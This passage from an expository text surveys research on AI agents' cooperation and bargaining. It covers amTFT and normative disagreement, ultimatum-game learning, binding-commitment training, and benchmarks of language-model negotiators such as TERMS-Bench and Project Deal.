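Lerer and Peysakhovich compared amTFT with three other strategies in Coins. One of them, Grim, switches permanently to selfish play as soon as its partner makes a move that differs from Grim's own cooperative strategy.

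| Strategy | Payoff with a copy | Payoff with a selfish associate, relative to a selfish player's | How much more an associate earns by cooperating than by being selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Even two copies of Grim end up defecting against each other, because there are many harmless ways to walk to a coin and Grim treats each unfamiliar one as a betrayal. amTFT looks at payoffs instead, so it can accept any way of cooperating that gives the other player no more than its due. Lerer and Peysakhovich also found that a new selfish learner trained against a fixed amTFT agent learned to cooperate, whereas one trained with an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it.

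amTFT cannot accept a different division of the gains. Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that all cooperative strategies split the total in the same way. They acknowledged that agents would otherwise also have to agree on a split, and left that problem open.

### Two fair offers that look like defection

Suppose two agents share a machine that only one can use at a time. Row earns 8 from using it for a round, and Column earns 4. If both try to take it, each gets 1.

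| | Column yields | Column takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Row takes** | 8, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player can secure 1 by always taking. Row's designer thinks fairness means equal turns, which would average 4 for Row and 2 for Column. Column's designer thinks it means equal earnings, so Row should have the machine one round in three and both would average 2.67. Either agreement gives both players much more than 1. Suppose both agents work like amTFT, each with its own designer's standard of fairness.

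| Round | Whose turn by Row's standard? | Whose turn by Column's standard? | What they do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row's | Row's | Row takes | 8, 0 |
| 2 | Column's | Column's | Column takes | 0, 4 |
| 3 | Row's | Column's | Both take | 1, 1 |
| 4 and 5 | | | Both punish by taking | 1, 1 |

In round 3, Row expects Column to yield and get 0, but Column takes and gets 1. Row sees this as a profitable defection, and Column sees Row's move the same way. Two rounds of punishment make the supposed defection unprofitable, and then both restart their schedules. Row averages 2.2 and Column 1.4, so each does worse than it would under the other's standard. If they punished forever, both would get 1.

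Stastny and colleagues call this problem normative disagreement and study it in four games. Two of them, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a version of Coins, have one obvious way to cooperate, while the other two have several. In an asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, matching on one option pays the players 4 and 1, matching on the other pays 2 each, and a mismatch pays nothing, so the first option has the higher total but the second is better for the worse-off player. In an asymmetric Coin Game, both players can collect a shared coin together, which produces the highest total but favours one of them. To make the payoffs more equal, the other player can sometimes collect a coin that only it can use.

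The team trained agents separately and then paired them, a test known as cross-play. Agents generally cooperated in the games with one obvious compromise. In the other two games, agents with the same standard did slightly worse than in self-play, and those with different standards did much worse.

The failures differed between the two games. In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, neither player gains from a mismatch, so amTFT doesn't classify it as defection and, having no other way to react, continues as before. In the asymmetric Coin Game, amTFT classifies some of the moves that follow from the other standard as defection and punishes them.

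LOLA agents have no explicit standard, but they had the same problem. In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, different training runs settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from those runs then failed when paired with each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents from separate runs all cooperated, so success in that game does not show that a shaper will accept an unfamiliar compromise.

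### Accepting any standard on a list

Stastny and colleagues then gave amTFT a list of permitted standards. The agent starts with one of them. If the other player appears to be following a different one, the agent draws a new standard at random from the list. It punishes only moves that don't seem to fit any permitted standard. The team calls such agents norm-adaptive.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* reports the following cross-play scores for the asymmetric Coin Game. The scores are based on two standards for judging an outcome, the total payoff and the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality. A score of 1 means the outcome was the best possible by at least one standard, and 0 means cooperation failed.

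| Standards the first player accepts | Second player accepts total only | Second player accepts equality only | Second player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first player looks only at the total and the second cares about equality, the score is 0.12. It rises to 0.69 if the second player also accepts the first's standard, and to 0.91 if the first player also accepts the second's, so one flexible player is enough to avoid most of the loss in score.

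When the standards are swapped, the score is 0.92 even though neither agent is flexible. This is probably because each agent then holds the standard that favours the other, so neither takes more than the other is willing to give. Designers who choose standards for their own agents are more likely to produce the combination that scored 0.12.

### The price of flexibility

An associate that knows an agent's list can insist on whichever standard on it suits the associate best. In the example of the shared machine, each designer can allow one standard or both. If both agents are flexible, assume that they are equally likely to settle on either standard. Ignoring the few rounds it takes to settle, the averages are:

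| | Column accepts only equal earnings | Column accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Row accepts only equal turns** | 2.2, 1.4 | 4, 2 |
| **Row accepts both** | 2.67, 2.67 | 3.33, 2.33 |

The designers are now playing Chicken. Row and Column each do better by insisting if the other is flexible, and by being flexible if the other insists. A designer who could bind its agent to one standard, and prove it before the other designer did, would get its way.

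Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can avoid this. Suppose each standard comes with punishments that make it an equilibrium, and each agent holds the standard that favours itself, equal turns for Row and equal earnings for Column. Row cannot average more than 2.67, because otherwise it would gain by departing from the equal-earnings agreement, and that agreement would not be an equilibrium. For the same reason, Column cannot average more than 2. Two inflexible agents can therefore reach at most 2.67 and 2. Compared with either agreement, this is worse for one player and no better for the other. To do better, at least one agent has to yield in a way that rewards the other for insisting.

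One reply is that agents lose less through flexibility than through conflict. Stastny and colleagues point out that adding a standard to an agent's list can leave both sides better off. In the example, this is true if the agent's partner insists on one standard. Column gains 0.6 per round by accepting Row's terms when Row will not budge, but loses 0.33 if Row would have given way. Column therefore does better by being flexible if more than about 36 per cent of the partners it meets are inflexible. Row has more to lose by giving way, and its threshold is about 59 per cent.

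The list can also leave out terms that no impartial standard would recommend. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with two efficient outcomes, one paying the players 15 and 10 and the other paying them 1 and 11. An agent can refuse the second outcome without turning down anything a reasonable associate would demand. Refusing such terms limits how far an associate can push the agent, but it does not help with the machine, where both standards are reasonable.

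An agent could instead favour the standard it prefers when it redraws. Suppose Row and Column both accept both standards, but each draws its own favourite nine times in ten. The chance that they draw the same one is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent, against 50 per cent for unbiased draws. On average they clash 4.6 times before they agree, instead of once. An inflexible associate still gets its way, but it takes longer. Keeping the list secret would have much the same effect, because an associate can discover what the agent accepts by holding out.

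Stastny and colleagues suggest that future work train agents to discuss which principles should decide between standards. This could resolve some disagreements, but it could also replace them with disagreements about the principles. The paper compares four well-known standards on five desirable properties, and none of the four has them all. The Nash bargaining solution, for instance, does not change if one player's payoffs are measured in different units, but it can leave a player worse off when there is more to share. Maximising the smaller of the two players' gains has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Two agents that rank these properties differently will still disagree about which standard to use.

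All of these replies depend on each agent knowing what the other earns, and norm-adaptive agents need this knowledge to recognise another standard. In the example, Row could claim that the machine is worth only 4 to it. If Column believed this, it would think that equal turns produce equal earnings, and Row would get its preferred terms even if Column accepted only its own standard.

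## Can an agent learn when to say yes to an explicit offer?

S#'s spoken proposals are not binding, and an associate can respond with words, with moves or not at all. Other researchers have studied stricter settings, where an offer is a number or a list of actions and accepting it is a separate choice. This makes it easier to see what an agent has learned about accepting.

The simplest case is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or refuses, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder that cares only about money should accept anything above zero, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. Game theorists call this the subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response even in situations that never come up. The game has many other Nash equilibria. For example,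 if the responder refuses anything below 4 out of 10 and the proposer offers 4, neither gains by changing strategy alone, although the responder would do better to accept 3 if it were offered.

### A refusal costs the proposer more

Suppose the proposer offers 1 out of 10. If the responder refuses, it loses 1 and the proposer loses 9. The proposer therefore has a strong reason to change its offer, while the responder has only a weak reason to stop refusing. *Learning to be imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) argued from the game's payoffs that responders are more likely than proposers to be "noisy", meaning they depart more often from their best choice. The paper showed that learning then readily leads to Nash equilibria that are not subgame-perfect.

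This can happen with two naive learners. The proposer offers 1 with probability p and otherwise offers 4. The responder always accepts 4 and accepts 1 with probability a. The proposer therefore averages 9a from offering 1 and 6 from offering 4, while the responder gains an average of p per round by accepting offers of 1 instead of refusing them. Each learner changes its probability by 0.05 times what it stands to gain.

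| Step | Chance that the proposer offers 1 | Chance that the responder accepts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 38% | 42.5% |
| 2 | 27% | 44% |
| 3 | 17% | 46% |
| 4 | 8% | 47% |
| 5 | 0% | 47% |

The proposer stops making low offers before the responder has learned to accept them, so the responder gets no more low offers to learn from. It earns 4 a round without having planned to hold out. But if it had accepted 60 per cent of low offers at the start, the proposer would have returned to offering 1, and the responder would have learned to accept it every time.

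Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, dispute how much the weak signal explains. They find that Gale and colleagues' results come mainly from bias in the mutations, the random strategy changes that such models keep introducing. If mutations create refusing responders more often than accepting ones, that alone can make refusals persist. The example above shows that slow learning can be enough without mutations, though its result depends on the starting point.

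### One number for offering and accepting

de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2008), in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, let learners choose any amount from 0 to 10. Their agents use learning automata, simple learners that keep a bell curve over possible amounts. In each round an automaton tries both the mean of its curve and an amount drawn at random from it, and then compares the two payoffs:

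change in mean = λ × (payoff from trial − payoff from mean)/spread × (trial − mean)/spread

The learning rate λ is 0.02. Suppose a proposer has a mean of 4 and a spread of 1, and offers 4.5 to a responder that wants at least 4.2. The responder refuses 4 and accepts 4.5, so the payoffs are 0 and 5.5, and the mean rises by 0.02 × 5.5 × 0.5, or 0.055. The spread normally shrinks as the automaton learns, and dividing by a very small spread makes the steps enormous. De Jong and colleagues had seen means jump past a billion, so they limited the payoff difference divided by the spread to between −1 and 1. With this limit, the mean in the example rises by only 0.01.

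Agreement can also fail because nobody learns. If the responder refuses both amounts, both payoffs are 0 and the formula leaves the mean unchanged. De Jong and colleagues therefore added a rule that makes the proposer raise its offer and the responder lower its minimum when this happens. The size of the change depends on the distance between the trial and the mean, not on how much money each player lost. A double refusal so affects both roles equally, which removes the asymmetry that Gale and colleagues relied on.

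In early tests with separate automata for offering and accepting, offers moved towards the lowest amount that any other agent would accept. When two learners played with a fixed agent that offered 4.5 but accepted 1, both learned to offer and accept 1. Each agent's offer and minimum ended up close together, so de Jong and colleagues gave each agent a single automaton for the main experiments. Each agent then offers the amount it has learned and accepts that amount or more, so the main experiments can't show whether an agent is better at learning to offer than at learning to accept.

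Groups made up only of learners usually drifted towards 0. De Jong and colleagues call this an artefact of the learning method. One likely reason is that a responder never gains in the same round by demanding more. A higher minimum benefits the responder only if it leads to better offers later, and the automaton does not take later offers into account.

### Partners who never lower their price

To counter the drift, de Jong and colleagues added agents that always offered 4.5 and refused anything less. They placed up to 10,000 agents in a network where a few had many neighbours and most had few. Neighbours played each other in random roles, for about 3,000 games per agent. Half of the learners started near 0 and half near 4.5.

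In some runs, agents could also rewire their links. If a neighbour offered less than an agent's minimum, the agent might drop that neighbour and link to one of the neighbour's neighbours instead. The bigger the shortfall, the more likely the agent was to do this. The table shows results for 200 agents. The average amount includes the fixed agents.

| Share of fixed agents | Average amount, no rewiring | Games agreed, no rewiring | Average amount, rewiring | Games agreed, rewiring |
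|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 63% | 0.01 | 62% |
| 30% | 2.64 | 57% | 4.45 | 87% |
| 50% | 4.17 | 70% | 4.47 | 91% |
| 80% | 4.47 | 88% | 4.49 | 97% |

Without fixed agents, the learners nearly agreed on 0, yet more than a third of their games still ended in refusal, because an agent that requires 0.010 turns down even 0.009. With 30 per cent fixed agents and no rewiring, the learners averaged about 1.8, so the fixed agents refused most of their offers. Rewiring raised agreement to 80 to 90 per cent, which is typical of people, although agents used it in only a small fraction of games.

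More freedom to choose partners did not help. When agents could decline to play with neighbours they expected to offer too little, only about half of the games took place, and the group struggled greatly to agree on a common amount. The agents were avoiding the partners they could have learned from.

The learners that started near 0 eventually adopted terms that others insisted on. But they were willing to accept 4.5 from the beginning, so they only had to learn to offer it.

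### A separate network for accepting

Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network to decide whether to accept an offer and another to make counter-offers. The agent and its counterpart divide three items, which the agent values at 1, 2 and 3 and its counterpart values at 3, 2 and 1. If they split every item equally, each gets 3. If each takes the item it values most and they split the item they both value at 2, each gets 4, which is the Nash bargaining solution. The agent gets −1 if they don't reach a deal within 20 rounds.

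Chang began with bidders that concede on a fixed schedule. Because they ignore what the agent does, accepting is only a matter of timing. Take a single item worth 1, a bidder whose concessions rise evenly to the whole item by round 20, and a payoff that shrinks by 10 per cent a round. Accepting in round 5 is worth about 0.15, in round 9 or 10 about 0.17, and in round 19 about 0.13. In general:

best round to accept = −1/(c × ln δ), or the deadline if that comes sooner

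where c is larger for bidders that concede earlier and δ is the share of the payoff that remains after each round. Without discounting, the agent should wait as long as it can, but the network tended to accept somewhat early because of the penalty for missing the deadline. Its timing was good only where mistakes were expensive. It missed the best round by 1 on average with the bidder that conceded fastest, and by nearly 12 with one that conceded at an almost constant rate.

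Chang then trained the agent with two tit-for-tat bidders, which concede more when the agent concedes more. Only the neural agent could accept in these games, so every deal was a bidder's proposal. The simpler bidder measured concessions by how much they reduced its own payoff, and gave away the item it valued most, although the agent valued that item least. The agent learned to demand all of the other two items in its own bids and ended with more than 3, which Chang counts as exploitation.

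The more sophisticated bidder estimated the agent's values from its past offers. It matched the size of the agent's concessions and, among offers that conceded that much, chose the one it estimated the agent would like best. With this bidder, the agent learned to accept a deal worth close to 4 to each side after four moves, because delay reduced its payoff. This is a clear case of an agent learning to accept a good compromise, but the agent relied heavily on the bidder to find efficient terms and had trained with that same bidder.

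When Chang trained the two networks with each other, the accepting network at first took whatever it was offered. After about 1,600 rounds of training, it began to refuse by letting the deadline pass, which hurt both sides, and the offering network responded with better terms. Chang compares this to a non-credible threat, which a rational player would not carry out because it would hurt itself too. The refusals need not have been planned, since a responder that sometimes refuses for any reason gives the proposer an incentive to offer more, as in the ultimatum game.

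### Agreements that bind

In the ultimatum game a deal takes effect as soon as the responder accepts it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that agrees to cooperate still has to rely on the other to do the same. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, remove this risk with what they call Markov Commitment Games. Each round has three stages:

1. Every agent proposes an action for itself.
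2. Every agent sees all the proposals and votes for or against the joint plan.
3. If all vote in favour, the environment carries out the plan. If anyone votes against, each agent chooses its action freely.

In earlier work on commitment, players who could only rule out some of their own actions could not reach mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player that rules out defecting only makes itself easier to exploit. Players who commit on condition that others commit can reach it, but they have to reveal their strategies, and each commitment refers to the other's, possibly without end. A vote on a concrete plan also commits each player only if the others commit, but it doesn't require players to reveal their strategies or make commitments that refer to each other.

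In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Zhu and colleagues used, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Without a deal, both defect. The table shows how an agent should vote.

| Own proposal | Other's proposal | Payoff under the plan | Payoff without a deal | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | −1 | −2 | For |
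| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | −2 | For |
| Cooperate | Defect | −3 | −2 | Against |
| Defect | Defect | −2 | −2 | Either |

If both players vote this way, an agent that proposes to defect gets no deal and ends up with −2, so it does better to propose cooperation. Zhu and colleagues proved that proposing and accepting mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so learners still have to find the better one.

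The responder also gets a clearer reward signal than in the ultimatum game with its offer of 1. An agent's payoff is 1 lower if it rejects mutual cooperation or agrees to be exploited, and voting against a bad plan is rewarded immediately.

### Learning to propose, vote and act

Zhu and colleagues call their training method differentiable commitment learning, or DCL. Each agent has one policy for proposing, one for voting and one for acting without a deal. Training repeats these steps:

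1. The agents play a batch of games with their current policies.
2. Each agent learns to estimate its discounted future payoff from every combination of actions in every situation. These estimates depend on what the players do and not on what they proposed.
3. It improves its action policy using only the rounds without a deal.
4. It improves its voting policy by comparing the estimated value of the plan with that of playing without a deal. This comparison matters only where everyone else has voted in favour, since otherwise its vote changes nothing.
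5. It improves its proposals by working out how a different proposal would change everyone's votes, and what that would be worth to itself.

A yes-or-no vote provides no gradient to learn from, so DCL replaces it with a smooth approximation during training. Agents have access to each other's policies in the centralised version and estimate them from behaviour in the decentralised one. DCL accounts only for how another agent will respond to an offer, whereas LOLA accounts for how that agent will learn.

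Learning to vote well has to come before learning to propose well. Suppose the associate always proposes to cooperate. An agent then gains 1 more than with no deal if the associate accepts its proposal to cooperate, and 2 more if the associate accepts its proposal to defect. An associate that still votes at random accepts both proposals equally often, so the agent gains more by proposing to defect. Proposing to cooperate is better only when the associate accepts that proposal more than twice as often as a proposal to defect.

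To help the agents find good plans, one version of DCL adds a penalty to the training of proposals:

penalty = λ × the sum, over all players, of how much worse each expects to do under the plan than without a deal

Players who expect to do better under the plan count as zero in the penalty. The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty affects training. Agents can still vote against any plan.

### Results with binding plans

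Zhu and colleagues compared DCL with three alternatives, averaging results over ten training runs. The first trained each agent independently. The second added a mediator that recommended actions to maximise the total payoff, and agents could follow or ignore its recommendations. The third let agents agree on payments to each other.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DCL agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time, and to defect if there was no deal. The decentralised version learned the same behaviour, after larger swings. A mediator that only had to maximise the total payoff came second. A mediator that also had to respect each agent's interests did not settle on either cooperation or defection. Independent learners and those with payment contracts ended in mutual defection.

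In another game, Zhu and colleagues found that agents learned to take turns giving way when they could bind themselves to several rounds at once, but not under the other methods tested. If one player gives way and the other doesn't, they get −1 and 2 respectively, and any other combination gives both 0. Zhu and colleagues call the game purely conflicting, but players who take turns average 0.5 each, which is more than their maximin value of 0. A plan for a single round cannot achieve this average, since whoever gives way would be better off without the plan.

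The first player to give way takes no risk here, because the plan already includes its turn to gain. In the Block Game, by contrast, a player that went without the squares had to trust its associate to give them up in the next round. The DCL agents could accept turn-taking only because the designers had allowed longer plans. Proposals in this framework are lists of definite actions, so agents cannot yet propose, for example, letting chance decide who gives way.

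### Other kinds of contract

The failure of payment contracts in this comparison is weak evidence against contracts in general. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2.5, leaving each with 2.5. Cooperating then earns 3 instead of 2.5 with a cooperator, and 2.5 instead of 1 with a defector, so both players want to cooperate once they have signed. Both have a reason to sign, since they get 3 each instead of 1. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a suitable set of contracts and hand-written rules, without which the agents found no contract that all would accept. They also note that real agents may have no means of paying each other.

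Contracts can bind actions without involving payments. In a design by Hughes and colleagues (2020), each agent proposes a plan for everybody, and a plan is binding only if all of them propose it. An agent therefore accepts a plan by proposing the same one. For the board game Diplomacy, in which players form alliances while competing for territory, Kramár and colleagues (2022) had pairs of agents negotiate using the Nash bargaining solution. This gives both sides a common standard for choosing a deal, so they don't need to learn which terms to insist on. A DCL agent has no such standard and aims only for its own long-term payoff.

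### Who pays in a plan that everyone accepts?

When deals are binding, an agent doesn't have to worry that others will break them, but it still has to judge whether the terms are good enough. A DCL agent votes for any plan that it expects to be better than playing without a deal. It would vote to defect while its associate cooperates, and would accept an offer of 1 out of 10. Zhu and colleagues point out that it also refuses to cooperate with an associate that always proposes to defect, which protects it from exploitation, though it can still accept poor terms.

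Their tests with larger groups suggest how much this matters. Each agent could contribute to a common pool that grew by half, and DCL included the penalty for harmful proposals. Agents approved more than 99 per cent of joint plans in groups of two, three, five and ten. If the pool is shared equally and each agent contributes either 1 or nothing, each contributor adds 0.5 to the group's total payoff but does better than with no deal only if enough others contribute.

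| Agents | Total if all contribute | Total that DCL reached | Fewest contributors who all gain from the deal | Total with that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.997 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.491 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.989 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.659 | 7 | 3.5 |

The totals are close to what the groups would get if as many agents as possible contributed nothing while the deal stayed profitable for the rest. This suggests that the groups agree to such deals, which fits how the agents vote, though Zhu and colleagues do not report individual payoffs. With four contributors out of five, each contributor gets 0.2 and the free-rider gets 1.2, compared with 0.5 each if all five contributed. Nobody does worse than without a deal, so the penalty does not apply, and every agent has a reason to vote in favour.

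A contributor in this group has a strong bargaining position, because one vote against the plan lowers its own payoff by 0.2 and the free-rider's by 1.2. If the contributor refused for three rounds and the free-rider then agreed to contribute, the contributor would recover the 0.6 it had lost within two more rounds. But a DCL agent's vote depends only on the current situation and proposals, so it cannot refuse in response to the free-rider's earlier behavior. Training also discourages refusals, because each one immediately lowers the agent's payoff. Refusing had a similar drawback for Chang's accepting network, which still learned to refuse, but whole negotiations had to fail before the offers improved.

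## Do agents built on language models accept the right offers?

A DCL agent votes on each plan, so anyone can see which plans it accepts. An agent built on a language model negotiates in ordinary sentences and may make, refuse and accept several offers in one conversation. A deal at the end shows only that both sides agreed. To judge whether the agent accepts the right offers, we also need to know what the deal was worth to it and what it would have had without the deal.

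An agent can miss a deal by turning down an offer that beats its fallback and getting nothing better later. It can also take a bad deal, which is worse than its fallback or than another offer it already has. Each error has its own rate:

missed-deal rate = profitable final offers refused / profitable final offers received

bad-deal rate = bad offers accepted / bad offers received

The missed-deal rate counts only final offers, because refusing a good offer halfway through is often sensible haggling.

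Suppose a buyer can spend up to $50 in each of 20 negotiations. In 12 of them, the seller's cost is $30 and its last offer is $45. In the other 8, the seller's cost is $52 and its last offer is $55. The buyer accepts nine of the $45 offers and two of the $55 offers, so it misses 25 per cent of the good deals and takes 25 per cent of the bad ones. Its deal rate is 11 out of 20. A buyer that accepted eleven of the $45 offers and none of the $55 offers would have the same deal rate but make one mistake instead of five.

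If a second seller had already offered the same product for $40, accepting $45 would also be a bad deal, although it is within the budget. Without a second seller, $45 is better than nothing, but it gives the buyer only a small share of the gain:

buyer's share = (budget − price) / (budget − cost) = (50 − 45) / (50 − 30) = 0.25

The Nash bargaining solution is a price of $40, which gives each side half the surplus. Whether the buyer should have held out for $40 depends on whether the seller would have lowered the price that far. An experimenter can know this only by controlling the seller.

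### Buyers that spend too much

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over cars, electronics and real estate. Each model played both buyer and seller with every model, including itself, for 50 products at five budget levels, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. Budgets ranged from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the seller's wholesale cost. Buyers had instructions not to exceed their budget, and sellers had instructions not to go below cost.

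Another model read each of the buyer's replies and judged whether the buyer had accepted the seller's price. A purchase above budget therefore means the buyer accepted an offer it should have refused. A sale below cost is harder to classify, because the seller may have proposed the price itself or given in to a price the buyer proposed.

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
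| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

These percentages cover all negotiations, including the two-fifths in which the buyer's budget was at or above the retail price. No model overspent in those, so Qwen2.5-7B overspent in about 20 per cent of negotiations with the three tighter budgets. This is not its bad-deal rate, because calculating that would require knowing how many offers above budget it received.

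The lowest budget was below the seller's cost, so any deal was a mistake by at least one side. If the cost is $100 and the budget is $80, a price of $90 breaks both agents' instructions. Some weaker buyers in this position kept asking for a discount until the 30-round limit instead of accepting or walking away, even after the seller had stated its lowest price.

With generous budgets, most of the older or smaller models made a different error, sometimes paying more than the retail price even though they knew it from the start. In conversations that Zhu, Sun and colleagues examined, the seller asked about the budget early on, the buyer revealed it, and the seller quoted a price near it. The buyer accepted the offer, which was within its budget but above the retail price.

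Buyers also bargained less when they had more money. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. At high budgets, models tended to accept the seller's price as soon as they could afford it, although they were told to pay as little as possible. They were treating the budget as an aspiration level, which meant they began with the lowest standard they were allowed, whereas a satisficing agent begins with high demands and lowers them slowly.

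The study provides less evidence about missed deals. GPT-4o-mini overspent least. As a seller, it had the highest profit per deal but closed few deals, which suggests that it turned down profitable ones. However, the reported deal rates also include negotiations in which refusing was correct. All nine models now have successors.

### Paying the first business that answers

In most bargaining experiments, both sides can make and accept offers. Microsoft's simulated market, which Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe in *Magentic Marketplace*, separates these roles. Agents for restaurants or building contractors send order proposals, and customers' agents accept a proposal by paying for it. Customers' agents can also search, ask questions and negotiate by message, but they cannot send formal proposals.

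A customer's agent is supposed to find a business that meets every requirement at the lowest price. Its score for a purchase is:

utility = value of having the need met × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer needs and 0 otherwise. Suppose a meal is worth $40 to the customer. A complete order for $24 gives a utility of 16, and one for $18 gives 22. If the cheaper order lacks a required item, its utility is −18, which is worse than buying nothing.

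All the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely choosing the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 showed the least bias in the market for contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. Each experiment had five runs. Most of the stronger models showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results, so the order in which proposals arrived mattered much more than the order of the search results.

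Taking the first proposal is sometimes reasonable. If three businesses offer the same thing at the same price, the customer loses nothing by choosing the fastest. An agent that pays before a second proposal arrives has not passed over a better offer, but it has given up the chance to receive one. Accepting the first proposal is therefore a poor rule in a market where waiting does little harm and several businesses are likely to respond.

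Other results from the same market suggest that such haste can reduce customers' utility. When agents received 100 search results instead of 3, total customer utility fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more options contacted more unsuitable businesses, which made a poor early proposal more likely. They did not test this explanation separately, and most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible utility.

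The small model Qwen3-14B made both kinds of error, sometimes stopping before paying for anything and at other times buying repeatedly with no apparent standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests.

### Nearly every possible deal, at very different prices

When two language models bargain, it is hard to tell whether a bad outcome comes from one model's mistake or the other's skill. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces one side with a program that has a hidden price limit and known rules for making and accepting offers. A language model puts the program's moves into words but doesn't affect them.

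They tested each of 13 models in 1,800 negotiations, as both buyer and seller. In 1,200 of these, a deal could benefit both sides. In the other 600, the buyer's price limit was below the seller's. The program never offers or accepts a price beyond its own limit, so any deal in those 600 is the tested model's mistake. The table shows six of the models and a simple rule that gives up 30 per cent of its remaining room with each offer.

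| Agent | Possible deals missed | Deals made when none was possible | Average share of the gain when it made a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 4.9% | 0% | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.7% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1.8% | 0.17% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0% | 0.61 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.1% | 0% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.8% | 0% | 0.36 |
| Rule that concedes 30% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.39 |

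The 0.17 per cent for Qwen3.6-Plus is a single deal out of 600, and no other model made such a deal. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, every model reached a deal in at least 95 per cent of the cases where one was possible. This is much better than the weaker buyers of 2025 did, although the settings differ. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

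Avoiding these two errors is fairly easy. The simple rule also avoids them, because it keeps conceding but never goes beyond its limit. The models differ more in how much of the gain they keep. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro missed almost no deals but kept about half the gain, while GLM-5.1 kept nearly three-quarters and missed about one deal in twenty. GLM-5.1 may have missed some of those deals because it held out for better terms.

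The benchmark mainly counts outcomes, so a missed deal may mean that the model refused a good offer or that it asked for too much in its own offers. A model can also make mistakes that don't affect the outcome. GLM-5.1 sometimes broke its own price limit when no deal was possible, but it ended up with no bad deals.

Zhang and colleagues also gave models information about the program's hidden characteristics to see what was holding them back. They measured how much this closed the gap between each model's results and those of a strategy computed from the program's actual rules. Giving the models the best possible estimate of those characteristics after every round closed only 1 per cent of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18 per cent for Grok 4.20. Telling these two models the exact characteristics closed all or nearly all of it. For GPT-4o-mini, 98 per cent of the gap remained even then. Similarly,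 GPT-4 could predict the other player's moves in the Battle of the Sexes but did not use the prediction.

### Trading for real people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude which belongings they wanted to sell, what they wanted to buy, and at what prices. Their agents then traded without consulting them. Each employee had $100 to spend. There were four parallel runs, and the employees exchanged the goods after only one of them. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

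Two of the runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For items that sold in at least two runs, Opus sellers got $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when it was sold through Opus and $38 when it was sold through Haiku.

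An agent that accepted offers more readily would tend to make more deals but at worse prices. Opus got better prices as well as more deals, so it must have done something else well, such as finding buyers or making more attractive offers. The published results don't include an acceptance rate, but the employees stated their prices beforehand, so the records could in principle show how often each agent refused an offer its owner would have wanted.

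The owners were poor judges of this. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. One person's agent bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned. An agent that knew what he had at home might have declined the offer, though Anthropic saw the purchase as an uncannily accurate guess at his taste.

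### Training a buyer on its profits

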